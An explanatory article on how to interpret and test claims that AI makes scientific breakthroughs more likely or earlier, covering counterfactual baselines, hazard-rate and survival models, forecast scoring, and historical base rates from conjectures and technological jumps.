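# Forecasting whether AI makes scientific breakthroughs more likely or earlier, and how to test such claims

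## What does it mean to say that AI makes a breakthrough more likely or earlier?

Forecasts about AI and scientific discovery estimate how much more likely a discovery becomes, or how much sooner it arrives, because researchers can use AI. Executives, officials, scientists and professional forecasters all make them. Some forecasts concern a single problem, such as building a commercial fusion plant or proving a famous conjecture, and others concern science as a whole. They are hard to check because each one involves a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody can observe.

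Kevin Weil, who led the science division of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) until April 2026, made one of the boldest claims of this kind. On the company's podcast, in OpenAI's *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025), Weil asked whether OpenAI could help scientists do the next 25 years of research in five. The page for a company event a month later, OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), describes an ambition to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5". Buntz's *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (2026) reports that Weil told an industry summit in February 2026 that if scientists could do "the next 25 years of science in the next five years instead", the world would reach 2030 with "the technology and the science of 2050". All three versions are goals or conditional statements, and none includes a probability.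 On the podcast, Weil also conceded that the results so far were "not yet maybe large breakthroughs, call them small breakthroughs". Weil has since left and OpenAI has dismantled the division, as The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported, but most of the five years remain.

The US government chose a smaller number for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to research in the national laboratories and beyond. President Trump signed the order launching it in November 2025. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), gives the aim as to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), contains no such target. Officials have also described what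 will double in different ways. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) quotes Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, speaking in June 2026 of the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". In a letter that opens the Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), Gil added a promise of "compressing timelines for critical discoveries from years to months". A year after the launch, Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, still gave the aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

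Productivity is output divided by input, so doubling it could mean twice the discoveries for the same money or the same discoveries for half the money. The timing of the doubling also matters. Suppose spending stays level and output per dollar rises in a straight line to twice its present value over ten years. The decade then yields 15 years' worth of research at the old pace, so the Genesis target amounts to an average of 1.5 times that pace. Weil's figure of 25 years' worth in five years amounts to an average of 5 times the old pace.

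### Four kinds of claim

Weil and Gil mostly speak of science as a whole, while other people make claims about a single discovery or an afternoon's work. Such claims fall into four kinds, which need different evidence.

1. A higher probability by a date. The speaker gives the chance of a named event before a deadline, once with AI and once without it. Gil wants quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That is a goal with a deadline. It would become a claim of this kind if Gil added, say, "40% with AI and 25% without".
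2. An earlier date. The quantity here is the advance, meaning the number of calendar years by which a discovery comes earlier than it would have without AI. Gil's phrase about years and months points this way, though it leaves out both dates.
3. A faster rate of discovery across a field. The speaker promises more discoveries per year and leaves open which ones. Weil's 25 years in five is a claim of this kind, and so is the Genesis doubling if spending holds steady.
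4. Less working time per task. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week.

People switch from one kind to another without noticing, usually from the fourth to the second. A drug industry case shows why this is a mistake. Buntz mentions a report that an AI product from Anthropic cut the time needed to draft clinical study reports at the drug maker Novo Nordisk from over ten weeks to ten minutes. The following invented example assumes that report is accurate. A drug enters its final trial on 1 January 2027. The trial lasts four years, drafting the report takes ten weeks, the regulator then needs a year, and the drug has a 60% chance of proving good enough for approval.

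Without AI, any approval would come in mid-March 2032. With AI, it would come at the start of January. Drafting the report went about ten thousand times faster, but this saves only ten weeks on a path of more than five years. Whether AI makes approval "more likely" depends on the deadline. The chance of approval by 31 January 2032 rises from zero to 60%, while the chance by the end of 2032 is 60% with or without AI. If every company drafted its reports this fast, each drug would arrive ten weeks sooner, but after that one-time shift, the number of approvals each year would be the same as before.

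A faster rate of discovery does not necessarily bring any particular discovery closer. Buntz counted 11 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been marked as solved with AI involvement in the six weeks after Christmas 2025. But Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist who had checked the results, described these problems as "lowest hanging fruit" that had simple proofs using fairly standard techniques. The count was therefore weak evidence about when any one hard theorem would be proved, even though AI went on to prove much harder results in the autumn of 2026.

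### Without which AI?

All four kinds of claim are comparisons between what happens and what would have happened otherwise, which is called the counterfactual. The counterfactual never takes place, so we can only guess at it, and it is easy to guess carelessly.

The time AI saves should be measured against the work scientists would have done without it. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *A new golden age of discovery*, write that AI can compress the time that progress "would otherwise require". Their example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Finding one protein's structure by x-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, while AlphaFold's database offers 200 million predicted structures for free. At that price, finding all of them by crystallography would have cost some $20 trillion, so nobody would have done it. Without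 AlphaFold, biologists would have gone on working out the structures they most needed and done without the rest. The time AI saved is therefore far less than 200 million times several years.

"Without AI" can also mean several things. The most literal reading is a world with no AI at all. That world would be unfamiliar, because AI has been used in research for about seventy years. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* traces its use to the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved mathematical theorems. A second reading removes only language models (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text) and keeps specialised tools such as AlphaFold. A third keeps all current AI but assumes it stops improving, so the claim is about what further progress will add.

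The choice of baseline can change the answer severalfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a certain drug discovery by 2035 is 20% with no AI, 35% with specialised tools alone, 38% with AI frozen at today's level, and 45% with AI as it will really develop. Then AI adds 25 percentage points compared with no AI, 10 compared with specialised tools alone, and 7 compared with AI frozen at today's level.

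We also can't simply divide AI's total contribution between language models and specialised models. Codreanu and colleagues found that the two complement each other. Scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and data within a discipline. Removing either type also reduces the other's value, so the losses from removing each one separately can add up to more than AI's total contribution.

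According to CSIS, the Genesis order relies on redeploying existing resources and brings no new funding. Zhang writes that Gil has disputed reports of research funds going to Genesis from elsewhere in the department. If funds do move, the world without Genesis would have less AI, but it would also have the research those funds would have paid for.

For most purposes the frozen baseline seems the easiest to defend, because people have at least seen the situation it describes. But it needs a date, because AI frozen in November 2025, when Weil spoke of small breakthroughs, is much weaker than AI frozen in December 2026.

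### How a forecast gets a score

A forecast, strictly speaking, is the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated time. A forecaster usually starts with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If mathematicians solved 3 of 20 comparable problems in the last ten years, the starting estimate for the next ten is 15%. The forecaster then raises or lowers it to account for what has changed, including AI. The 20 problems are the reference class, and a different set would give a different starting estimate.

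The event also needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether it has happened. For example, Gil's other dated goal in the Axios interview was commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. Without such rules, two people could give that goal the same probability while disagreeing about whether one plant is enough, or whether a plant counts if it sells electricity only with the help of a subsidy.

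The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many forecasts. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since events with a 70% chance do not happen three times in ten.

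AI's contribution to a discovery is hard to test by scoring forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a discovery a 50% chance with AI and a 30% chance without it, and the discovery then happens. Only the 50% forecast can be scored, because the 30% forecast is about a world without AI, which did not occur. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record of predicting what will happen but no record of estimating how much AI contributed. A conditional forecast, which gives a probability assuming some other event happens, helps a little. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance of the discovery if the leading companies stop releasing stronger models, but that estimate can be scored only if they do stop.

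### What counts as a breakthrough

People use the word "breakthrough" loosely, as Weil's "small breakthroughs" shows. Forecasters can define it as a discovery that settles a question, or creates a capability, that specialists had named in advance as important. Naming these in advance matters most, because science produces so many results every year that someone looking back in December can always find some that look impressive and involved AI. Without a list from January, nobody can tell how many equally important questions stayed open.

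Publication counts are not a good measure of whether AI makes a breakthrough more likely or earlier. The Department of Energy's summaries of the Genesis summit report strong agreement in the sessions on productivity that counts of papers and citations are "poor proxies". More than 400 people attended the summit, mostly leaders from universities and science philanthropy. Participants' suggested replacements included the rate of progress on the Genesis mission's own list of challenges.

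Such a list exists. The order called for at least 20 challenges, and the department published 26 in February 2026 (Zhang 2026). Most are too loose to settle a forecast. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends fewer challenges with measurable outcomes and highlights one that already has them: delivering nuclear reactors twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. Those targets are worthwhile, but they concern cost and delivery more than discovery, and "twice as fast" again needs a baseline. The order also requires the department to review and update the list every year. A forecaster who relies on it should therefore cite a dated version, since later ones may omit the difficult challenges.

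Naming breakthroughs beforehand leaves out surprises. Nobody was looking for X-rays when Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895. If AI is especially good at finding things that no specialist thought to look for, a list of known questions will understate its effect. Naming breakthroughs beforehand is probably still better, because otherwise the person making the claim can choose the evidence afterwards.

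### Judgements made after the discovery

Much of what people say about AI and science is attribution, a judgement made after a discovery about how much of it was due to AI, rather than forecasting. At the OpenAI event in December 2025, Brian Spears, a fusion physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described getting from an idea to a starting point for the laboratory's large simulations in a few hours, a step that should have taken months. Spears knows the work and may well be right, but only the hours were recorded. The months are an estimate of the time needed without AI, and no later event will test that estimate as one would test a forecast. The same is true of larger claims that AI has done "years of work".

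Occasionally, a discovery made without AI can be compared with a model's attempt at the same problem. On the podcast with Weil, the physicist Alex Lupsasca, who had joined OpenAI, described testing one of its models on an equation from black-hole physics whose hidden symmetries he had found after long effort. The model ran for five minutes and answered that there were none. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, suggested an easier version of the problem, which the model solved in nine minutes. Given the hard version again, it found the right answer in eighteen. The working time is striking, but the model didn't make the discovery any earlier, because Lupsasca had already published the symmetries that June. Even the eighteen-minute solution depended partly on the two people who thought of trying the easier version first.

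## How does "more likely" convert into "years earlier"?

"More likely" and "years earlier" can describe the same effect, but converting one into the other requires a model of how long problems stay unsolved. The simplest model uses the hazard rate, the chance per year that someone solves a problem that is still open. Much of the best advice on how to avoid misreading hazard rates comes from medical statisticians, who use them to study how long patients live or stay free of disease.

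### A constant hazard rate

Call the hazard rate h and assume that it never changes. Divide the next T years into n short, equal periods. The chance of a solution in each period is about hT/n, so the chance that the problem is still open after all of them is (1 − hT/n)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−hT), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Plotted against T, it gives the survival curve, the share of problems still unsolved after a given time. Three formulas follow:

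- The chance of a solution within T years is 1 − exp(−hT).
- The median wait, after which half of such problems have a solution, is ln 2 / h, or about 0.693/h. This is the time at which the survival curve reaches one half.
- The mean wait is 1/h, the area under the survival curve. It is 44% longer than the median because a few problems stay open for a very long time.

If the yearly chance of a solution is constant, the time a problem has been open makes no difference, so a forecast should count only the years still to come. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found that a rate of 1% a year fitted their data, and gave a 41% chance that P versus NP, a question about the limits of computation posed in 1971, would be settled by 2024. They write that this figure also allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but 1% a year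 over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024 gives 41% with no growth. The problem was still open in 2012, and the 12 years from then to 2024 give only 11%.

The model represents AI's effect with the hazard ratio k, which is the hazard rate with AI divided by h, the rate without it. If P is the chance of a solution by some deadline without AI, the chance with AI is Q = 1 − (1 − P)^k, and the median wait falls from ln 2 / h to ln 2 / (kh). Since k = ln(1 − Q) / ln(1 − P), the two probabilities for the same deadline also determine the advance in years. For example, if Gil's error-free quantum computers had a 25% chance of arriving within two years without AI and a 40% chance with it (both figures are invented), k would be 1.78 and the median wait would fall from 4.8 years to 2.7, an advance of 2.1 years.

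### One doubling, several headlines

As an illustration, take a conjecture with a median wait of 117 years, the figure that Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, fitted to a list of conjectures from Wikipedia. With a constant hazard rate, h is 0.693/117, or 0.59% a year, and the chance of a solution within 15 years is 8.5%. If AI doubles the hazard rate, that chance rises to 16.3%. A press office could truthfully describe the change in any of these ways:

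- AI adds 7.8 percentage points to the chance of a solution within 15 years.
- AI makes a solution within 15 years 91.5% more likely.
- AI brings the median date forward by 58.5 years.

The last sounds the most impressive, but even with AI the conjecture has an 84% chance of staying open for the next 15 years. With a tenfold increase (k = 10), the chance that it is resolved within 15 years is about 59%, and the median wait is 11.7 years.

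Doubling the hazard rate makes a solution 91.5% more likely, rather than 100%, because a problem can be solved only once. The medical article *Hazard ratio* explains that a hazard ratio compares risks at an instant, while a relative risk compares totals over a period, and that the two can differ considerably. If s is the chance that the problem stays open without AI, doubling the hazard rate changes that chance to s². The chance of a solution rises from 1 − s to 1 − s², which is (1 − s)(1 + s), so it is multiplied by 1 + s. An increase of 91.5% corresponds to s = 0.915. Over a short horizon s is close to 1 and the chance of a solution nearly doubles, while over a long horizon s is close to 0 and the chance hardly changes.

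| Horizon | Chance without AI | Chance with doubled hazard | Points added | "More likely" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.59% | 1.18% | 0.59 | 99.4% |
| 15 years | 8.5% | 16.3% | 7.8 | 91.5% |
| 50 years | 25.6% | 44.7% | 19.1 | 74.4% |
| 117 years | 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% |
| 234 years | 75% | 93.8% | 18.8 | 25% |

The gain in percentage points peaks at the median, and doubling the hazard rate adds at most 25 points for any problem. Under this model, AI cannot both "double the pace" and raise the probability of a discovery from 20% to 60%.

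The number of years depends even more on the baseline. The hazard ratio of 1.78 that brought the quantum computer forward by 2.1 years would bring the conjecture forward by 51 years. For this reason, the medical guidance in *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis* suggests looking at absolute differences alongside the ratio. In its example, a bladder cancer trial, a hazard ratio of 0.85 for death corresponds to two-year survival of 63% instead of 58%, or median survival 6.6 months longer. Both conversions need a figure from the untreated group. AI forecasts usually lack an equivalent figure because nobody has set aside a group of conjectures for mathematicians to work on without AI.

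### Three models of what AI does

Multiplying the hazard rate is only one way in which AI could act. Three simple models are worth separating:

1. Multiplied hazard. In every year, a problem that is still open is k times as likely to fall as it would have been without AI.
2. Compressed time. Every wait shrinks by the same factor, so with a factor of 2, a discovery due in 10 years arrives in 5 and one due in 60 arrives in 30.
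3. Fixed advance. Every discovery comes the same number of years earlier, whether it was due in 10 years or in 60.

Statisticians call the multiplied-hazard model proportional hazards and the compressed-time model accelerated failure time. Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003) note in *Survival Analysis Part II* that the two are the same when waiting times follow a Weibull distribution, a family of curves that includes the constant hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate, as in the 117-year conjecture, halving every wait is the same as doubling the hazard rate. The factors need not match when the hazard rate changes with time. If it grows in proportion to the time a problem has been open, halving every wait multiplies the hazard rate by four.

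The models give different results when something has to happen before a solution is possible. For example, a physics question might need a detector that takes ten years to build, after which the hazard rate is 10% a year. Without AI, the median wait is 16.9 years. In the table, each model's strength is set to bring the median forward by 3.5 years.

| | Without AI | Hazard doubled | Time compressed by 1.26 | Fixed advance of 3.5 years |
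|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of an answer by year | 11.1 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| 50% chance by year | 16.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 90% chance by year | 33.0 | 21.5 | 26.3 | 29.6 |

All three columns are consistent with the claim "AI brings the answer forward by 3.5 years". But the chance of an answer within ten years is zero with a doubled hazard, 23% with compressed time and 29% with a fixed advance. It is zero with a doubled hazard because the detector isn't ready by then. The order reverses for slow cases, where the doubled hazard saves over 11 years and the fixed advance still saves 3.5. McCaw, Kim and Wei (2022) describe the same problem in cancer research in *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials*. They warn that reporting both the difference in medians and the hazard ratio can lead to incoherent conclusions, because the first reflects only the middle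 of the curves and the second gives more weight to late differences. Which model fits a real project depends largely on whether AI can shorten stages such as building the detector.

Weil's goal of 25 years of science in five is compressed time with a factor of 5, but only for five years. If the old pace then returned, a discovery due in 10 years would arrive in 2, and everything due more than 25 years from now would arrive 20 years early. Individual hard problems would gain less than a fivefold speedup might lead readers to expect. The 117-year conjecture has a 2.9% chance of being solved in five ordinary years and a 13.8% chance in 25, so it would probably still be open after the five years even if OpenAI fully achieved its goal and the speedup applied equally to this conjecture. The Genesis target, 15 years' worth of research in ten, would raise the conjecture's chance of being solved over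 the decade from 5.8% to 8.5%.

AI that multiplies the hazard rate can still bring discoveries forward by only a fixed time, depending on what would have happened without it. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, distinguishes a "speed-up", which compresses humanity's future by a factor, from an "advancement", which shifts it by a fixed time. If a speed-up was going to happen anyway, causing it now results only in an advancement. The same reasoning applies to a single AI system. Suppose one company's model multiplies the hazard rate by ten, and an equally good rival would have appeared a year later. Without the first model, the hazard rate during that year would have been a tenth as high, so the model brings every later solution forward by nine tenths of a year, or about 11 months. Compared with a world that never gets such AI, the same model brings the median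 date of the 117-year conjecture forward by 105 years, but to claim credit for all 105, the company has to argue that nobody else would have built anything similar.

### Data that could separate the models

Researchers could test these models with a list of open problems drawn up before capable AI arrived, giving the year someone posed each problem, a rating of its difficulty and the date of any solution. A fixed advance would produce a burst of solutions, then a return to the old pace. With a hazard rate of 0.59% and an advance of ten years, 5.8% of the problems would be solved at once, and the rest would still be solved at 0.59% a year. Under the other two models, a multiplied hazard and compressed time, the faster pace would last. To tell those two apart, researchers would need problems whose hazard rate would have changed even without AI, such as those waiting for an instrument. Bradburn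 and colleagues recommend choosing whichever model fits better, but they add that sometimes both fit adequately.

However, a burst of solutions alone is weak evidence, because problems differ in difficulty. If 50 problems are easy, with a hazard rate of 5% a year, and 50 are hard, with a rate of 0.1%, about 2.5 would be solved in the first year without AI. If AI permanently multiplied every rate by ten, about 20 would be solved in the first year but only 2 in the sixth, roughly as many as would have been solved that year without AI. An observer who counted solutions would conclude that the effect had worn off, when k was still 10 and most of the easy problems had already been solved.

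Something like this may be happening with the Erdős problems, where AI first solved what Tao called the "lowest hanging fruit". *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) names clear exceptions among AI's solutions, such as the unit distance conjecture, and presents a selection of the most difficult and interesting problems that were still open. Forecasters can use that list to estimate k for hard problems separately, since k may differ between hard and easy problems.

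Past data are limited. Hisano and Sornette had only 144 conjectures, 60 of them settled. They tried four families of waiting-time curves, including the constant hazard rate, and found no significant difference in how well these fitted. The data from 2026 cover more problems. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used an AI model to read 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between March and August. They found 717 records of named open problems in papers whose authors disclosed a substantive contribution from AI, and the authors described 510 of these problems as fully resolved. That 71% share is not a success rate, because people rarely write papers about problems on which AI made no progress. A hazard rate requires the total number of open problems that could have been settled, which can't be obtained from papers about successes. Survival curves also require each problem's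 year of origin, which was available for only 329 of the records.

### A hazard rate that rises as AI improves

So far we have held k constant, but AI is improving quickly. When k changes, the chance of a solution by a deadline depends on the average value of k over the period. For the 117-year conjecture, if k is 10 throughout, the chance of a solution within 15 years is 59%. If k instead rises in a straight line from 1 now to 19 in year 15, its average is also 10, so the chance is the same. But the chance within five years is 26% with constant k and 11% with rising k. A single probability for a distant deadline therefore doesn't show when the effect is expected to arrive, but adding a probability for a nearer deadline would.

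Wider adoption also raises k, even if the models don't improve. Jin and colleagues found that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive AI use grew from 1.39% in March 2026 to 14.09% in August. Suppose that AI makes its users ten times as likely to solve a given problem, and that their share of the work on it equals their share of preprints. Then k for the whole field would have risen from 1.1 to 2.3 in five months. These assumptions are crude, since many people don't disclose their use of AI, but they show how a large effect for users can look small in a field's totals.

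*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI research in which each improvement makes the next one arrive faster. It derives the smallest number of waiting times between discoveries needed to tell a steadily rising rate from a constant one. At a 5% error level, the formula gives only about 69 discoveries if each one raises the rate by 1%, and about 15 if each raises it by 10%. But the formula is for an ideal observer who knows the initial rate, the size of the possible increase and the exact time of every discovery, while real observers see manuscripts, some of which later turn out to be wrong.

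### Problems that nobody may ever solve

Some problems may have no solution. A drug with the desired effect may not exist, and some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. If a share π of problems is never solved, the survival curve levels off at π instead of dropping to zero. Medical statisticians call this a cure model because patients who never relapse count as cured. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) explain that such a model sets a cured patient's waiting time to infinity.

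A single infinite wait makes the mean wait infinite. The mean advance is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so a claim that AI brings such discoveries forward by "an average of ten years" is meaningless unless it excludes problems that can't be solved. The median wait is still finite if π, the chance that a problem can't be solved, is below one half. If the 117-year conjecture has a 20% chance of being impossible to settle, and the old hazard rate applies otherwise, its median wait is 166 years, and doubling the hazard rate would halve that. If π is one half or more, there is no finite median either. AI might also solve a problem that people would never have solved without it, and that advance can't be expressed as a finite number of years. The probability of a discovery by a given date is still defined in all these cases.

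The medical guidance on hazard ratios mentions an alternative that gives an answer in years, the restricted mean. It is the average time a problem stays open within a fixed window. For the 117-year conjecture and a window of 15 years, the restricted mean is 14.4 years without AI and 13.7 with a doubled hazard rate. The saving is about seven months, much less than the 58.5 years above. With a tenfold hazard rate (k = 10), the saving is 4.4 years.

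Old problems that remain open are a poor basis for estimating π, because a survival curve can level off even when everyone will eventually have the event. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 such patients. Standard tests still found a group who would never have the event, and a cure model put its size at 54% to 56%, when the true figure was zero. With longer follow-up the estimate fell to about 25%, which also appeared precise. *survextrap*, an article on software for extending survival curves, adds that a group with no chance of the event produces exactly the same curve as a hazard rate that falls towards zero for everyone. A century of failure therefore can't show whether a conjecture is impossible or just very hard for the methods tried so far, and AI might bring new methods.

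Not knowing the hazard rate has a similar effect on the mean, even if every problem is solvable. Suppose the rate for a conjecture is constant but equally likely to be anything from zero to 1.2% a year. The chance of a solution within 15 years is still 8.5% and the median wait is 133 years, but the mean wait is infinite because rates very close to zero imply enormous waits. Li and colleagues prove a related result for their own model: uncertainty about how much progress speeds up further progress can make the mean wait infinite, even though the event is certain to happen. Past failure should also lower the estimated chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a method that treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. In the simplest version, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success next year after n years of failure is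 1/(n + 2). That gives 5.9% for a problem open for 15 years and 0.85% for one open for 115.

### What a claim has to state

These conversions work only if the claim supplies enough to convert. At a minimum, it needs five things:

1. The event, including which outcomes count. Of the 510 resolved problems that Jin and colleagues recorded, 181 ended with the conjecture turning out false, so "someone proves it" and "someone settles it" are different forecasts.
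2. The baseline, meaning which AI is absent from the comparison, as of what date, and how likely or how far off the event would be without it.
3. The date or horizon, without which "twice as likely" means little.
4. The size of the effect in absolute terms, as two probabilities or two dates. A ratio can be added but shouldn't stand alone.
5. The uncertainty, as a range for the effect itself. A range for the date of the discovery is a separate matter, because someone can be very unsure when a theorem will fall and fairly sure that AI halves the wait.

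This invented claim meets all five: "If AI stays at its December 2026 level, the chance that someone proves or disproves this conjecture by the end of 2036 is 30%. Further progress in AI raises that chance to 50%. The increase is probably between 5 and 35 percentage points." With a constant hazard rate and ten years to go, k is 1.9 and the median wait falls from 19.4 years to 10, an advance of 9.4 years. A reader who prefers one of the other models can recalculate the advance from the same probabilities.

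## How often did breakthroughs and sudden accelerations happen before AI?

Estimates of how soon a discovery would have come without AI are mostly based on historical records. Researchers have recorded how long conjectures stayed open, how abruptly technologies improved, and how often several people made the same discovery independently. Each record leaves out some cases, usually the failures, and these omissions can affect the base rate as much as the cases it includes.

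### How long conjectures stay open

The 117-year median wait used in the earlier examples comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2014 the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians posed and settled them. In 2020 it checked which had changed status, and Bergal then estimated the survival curve.

An estimate of how long problems take to solve should include those that are still open. We know only the minimum waiting time for an open problem, and statisticians call such a wait censored. Leaving out censored waits makes problems look easier than they are, because the longest waits are the most likely to be still running. In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland based an estimate in New Scientist on 18 solved problems, giving P versus NP a roughly 50% chance of being solved by 2024. As Hisano and Sornette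 recount, a reader correctly objected that the method ignored unsolved problems.

Bergal used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method that counts censored cases, here the conjectures still open, up to their current age. In an invented example with five conjectures, mathematicians settled three after 10, 30 and 80 years, and the other two are still open at ages 20 and 50. At year 10 all five count and one is settled, so the survival curve, which estimates the share still open, drops to 4/5, or 80%. By year 30 the conjecture aged 20 no longer counts, because nobody knows whether it will still be open at that age. One of the remaining three is settled, so the curve drops to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. At year 80 the last one is settled and the curve drops to zero. The median wait is 80 years, because that is when the curve first falls below 50%. The three settled conjectures alone would have given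 a median of 30.

The real curve also ends at zero, after 750 years. A constant hazard rate fits the rest closely. But Bergal lists several biases in the data. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the median wait look too short, or if it was especially hard, which would make it look too long. And few conjectures in the data are old enough to show what happens after the first few centuries.

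Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year implies a median wait of only 69 years. Their data also came from Wikipedia, so the two results don't confirm each other, but the gap between 69 and 117 years gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on the analysis. Hisano and Sornette think Wikipedia's list omits many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle, because a conjecture usually has to remain open for a long time before it becomes famous. A forecaster who applies either figure to a conjecture posed last year in a specialist journal will probably underestimate its chances of being settled.

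The number of people working on these problems has also changed. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures posed each year grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If problems and mathematicians grow at the same rate, each problem gets about the same attention over time, and a constant hazard rate is at least plausible. Still, they judged the data too sparse and the conditions too changeable to draw a meaningful conclusion about how mathematicians' productivity had changed.

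When many conjectures are open, some will be settled regularly even if each has only a small chance in a given year. Hisano and Sornette's list had 84 open conjectures. If each had a 0.59% chance of being settled per year, one would be settled about every two years, and the chance of at least one in any given year would be 39%. So "AI will help settle a famous conjecture next year" is a much weaker forecast than it sounds, unless the speaker names the conjecture.

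### The Millennium Prize Problems as a check

Using a list of problems fixed in advance avoids selective memory. In May 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. As of 2025, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted the proof in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the award in 2010, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*.

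The following calculation is an illustration that assumes a constant hazard rate, the same for all seven problems. Between May 2000 and May 2025, six problems stayed open for 25 years each and the seventh for about three. That makes 153 problem-years and one solution, or 0.65% a year. For the six remaining problems, the chance of at least one more solution is

- 1 − exp(−6 × 5/153), or 18%, within five years
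- 1 − exp(−6 × 15/153), or 44%, within fifteen years.

The count stops in 2025 so that it describes mathematics before AI could prove theorems this important. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

The rate is close to Bergal's 0.59%, but the agreement is weak evidence because the rate rests on a single solution. The 95% interval for one observed event runs from 0.02% to 3.6% per problem per year. Over fifteen years, that puts the chance of another solution between 1.5% and 96%. Hisano and Sornette's 1% a year fits the record just as well, since it predicts one or two solutions in 153 problem-years.

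A more basic objection is that the problems are much older than the prize. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 and Henri Poincaré his conjecture in 1904. Some of the starting dates are unclear, but by 2000 the seven problems had been open for roughly 450 years in total. Including those years gives one solution in about 600 problem-years, or 0.17% a year for each problem, and lowers the chance of another solution within fifteen years from 44% to 14%.

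This lower figure is probably too low. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose "classic problems that have resisted solution" (*The Millennium Prize Problems*), so a problem solved in 1980 could not have made the list. The 450 years were therefore certain to contain no solutions, however easy such problems were in general, and we can't estimate the hazard rate from them. An estimate would also have to include comparable problems that mathematicians solved before 2000, and nobody made a list of those in advance.

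The objection does hold in another respect, because problems that have survived a century of effort are likely to be harder than others that looked equally difficult when they were new. The institute's advisers also set out to record some of the hardest problems of the day. The 0.65% rate is therefore a base rate for famous problems that have long gone unsolved, and perhaps only for those with a million-dollar prize.

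### How large past jumps were

Many technologies improve by degrees, unlike conjectures, which are either open or settled, so their history can show whether progress ever suddenly sped up. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures the size of a sudden jump by how many years of progress at the past rate it represents. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. AI Impacts subtracts the five years that passed and counts a jump of 95 years.

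The group called a jump large if it came to at least 100 years. A researcher then judged whether the jump was robust, meaning that it clearly broke with a well-established trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the number of trends at 37, while the project's main page counts 38. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust:

| Event | Year | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
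| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| The steamship Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | The same |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
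| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

Most of the entries in the table are feats of engineering. Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor came soon after a change in basic science, so the table is of little use for estimating a base rate of scientific breakthroughs. Some famous advances are missing. Penicillin caused no sudden break in the trend of American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard tool for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

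The size of a jump doesn't measure how much earlier a breakthrough came than it otherwise would have. AI Impacts puts the jump from the first transatlantic cable at 2,085 years, because ships had been getting faster so slowly. But telegraphs already worked on land, and without the cable's backers, someone else would surely have laid one across the ocean before long. Grace suggests that the persistence of Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts to lay a cable, may have brought fast communication across the Atlantic forward by years. This is the sense of "advance" used for AI, and it is hundreds of times smaller than the jump.

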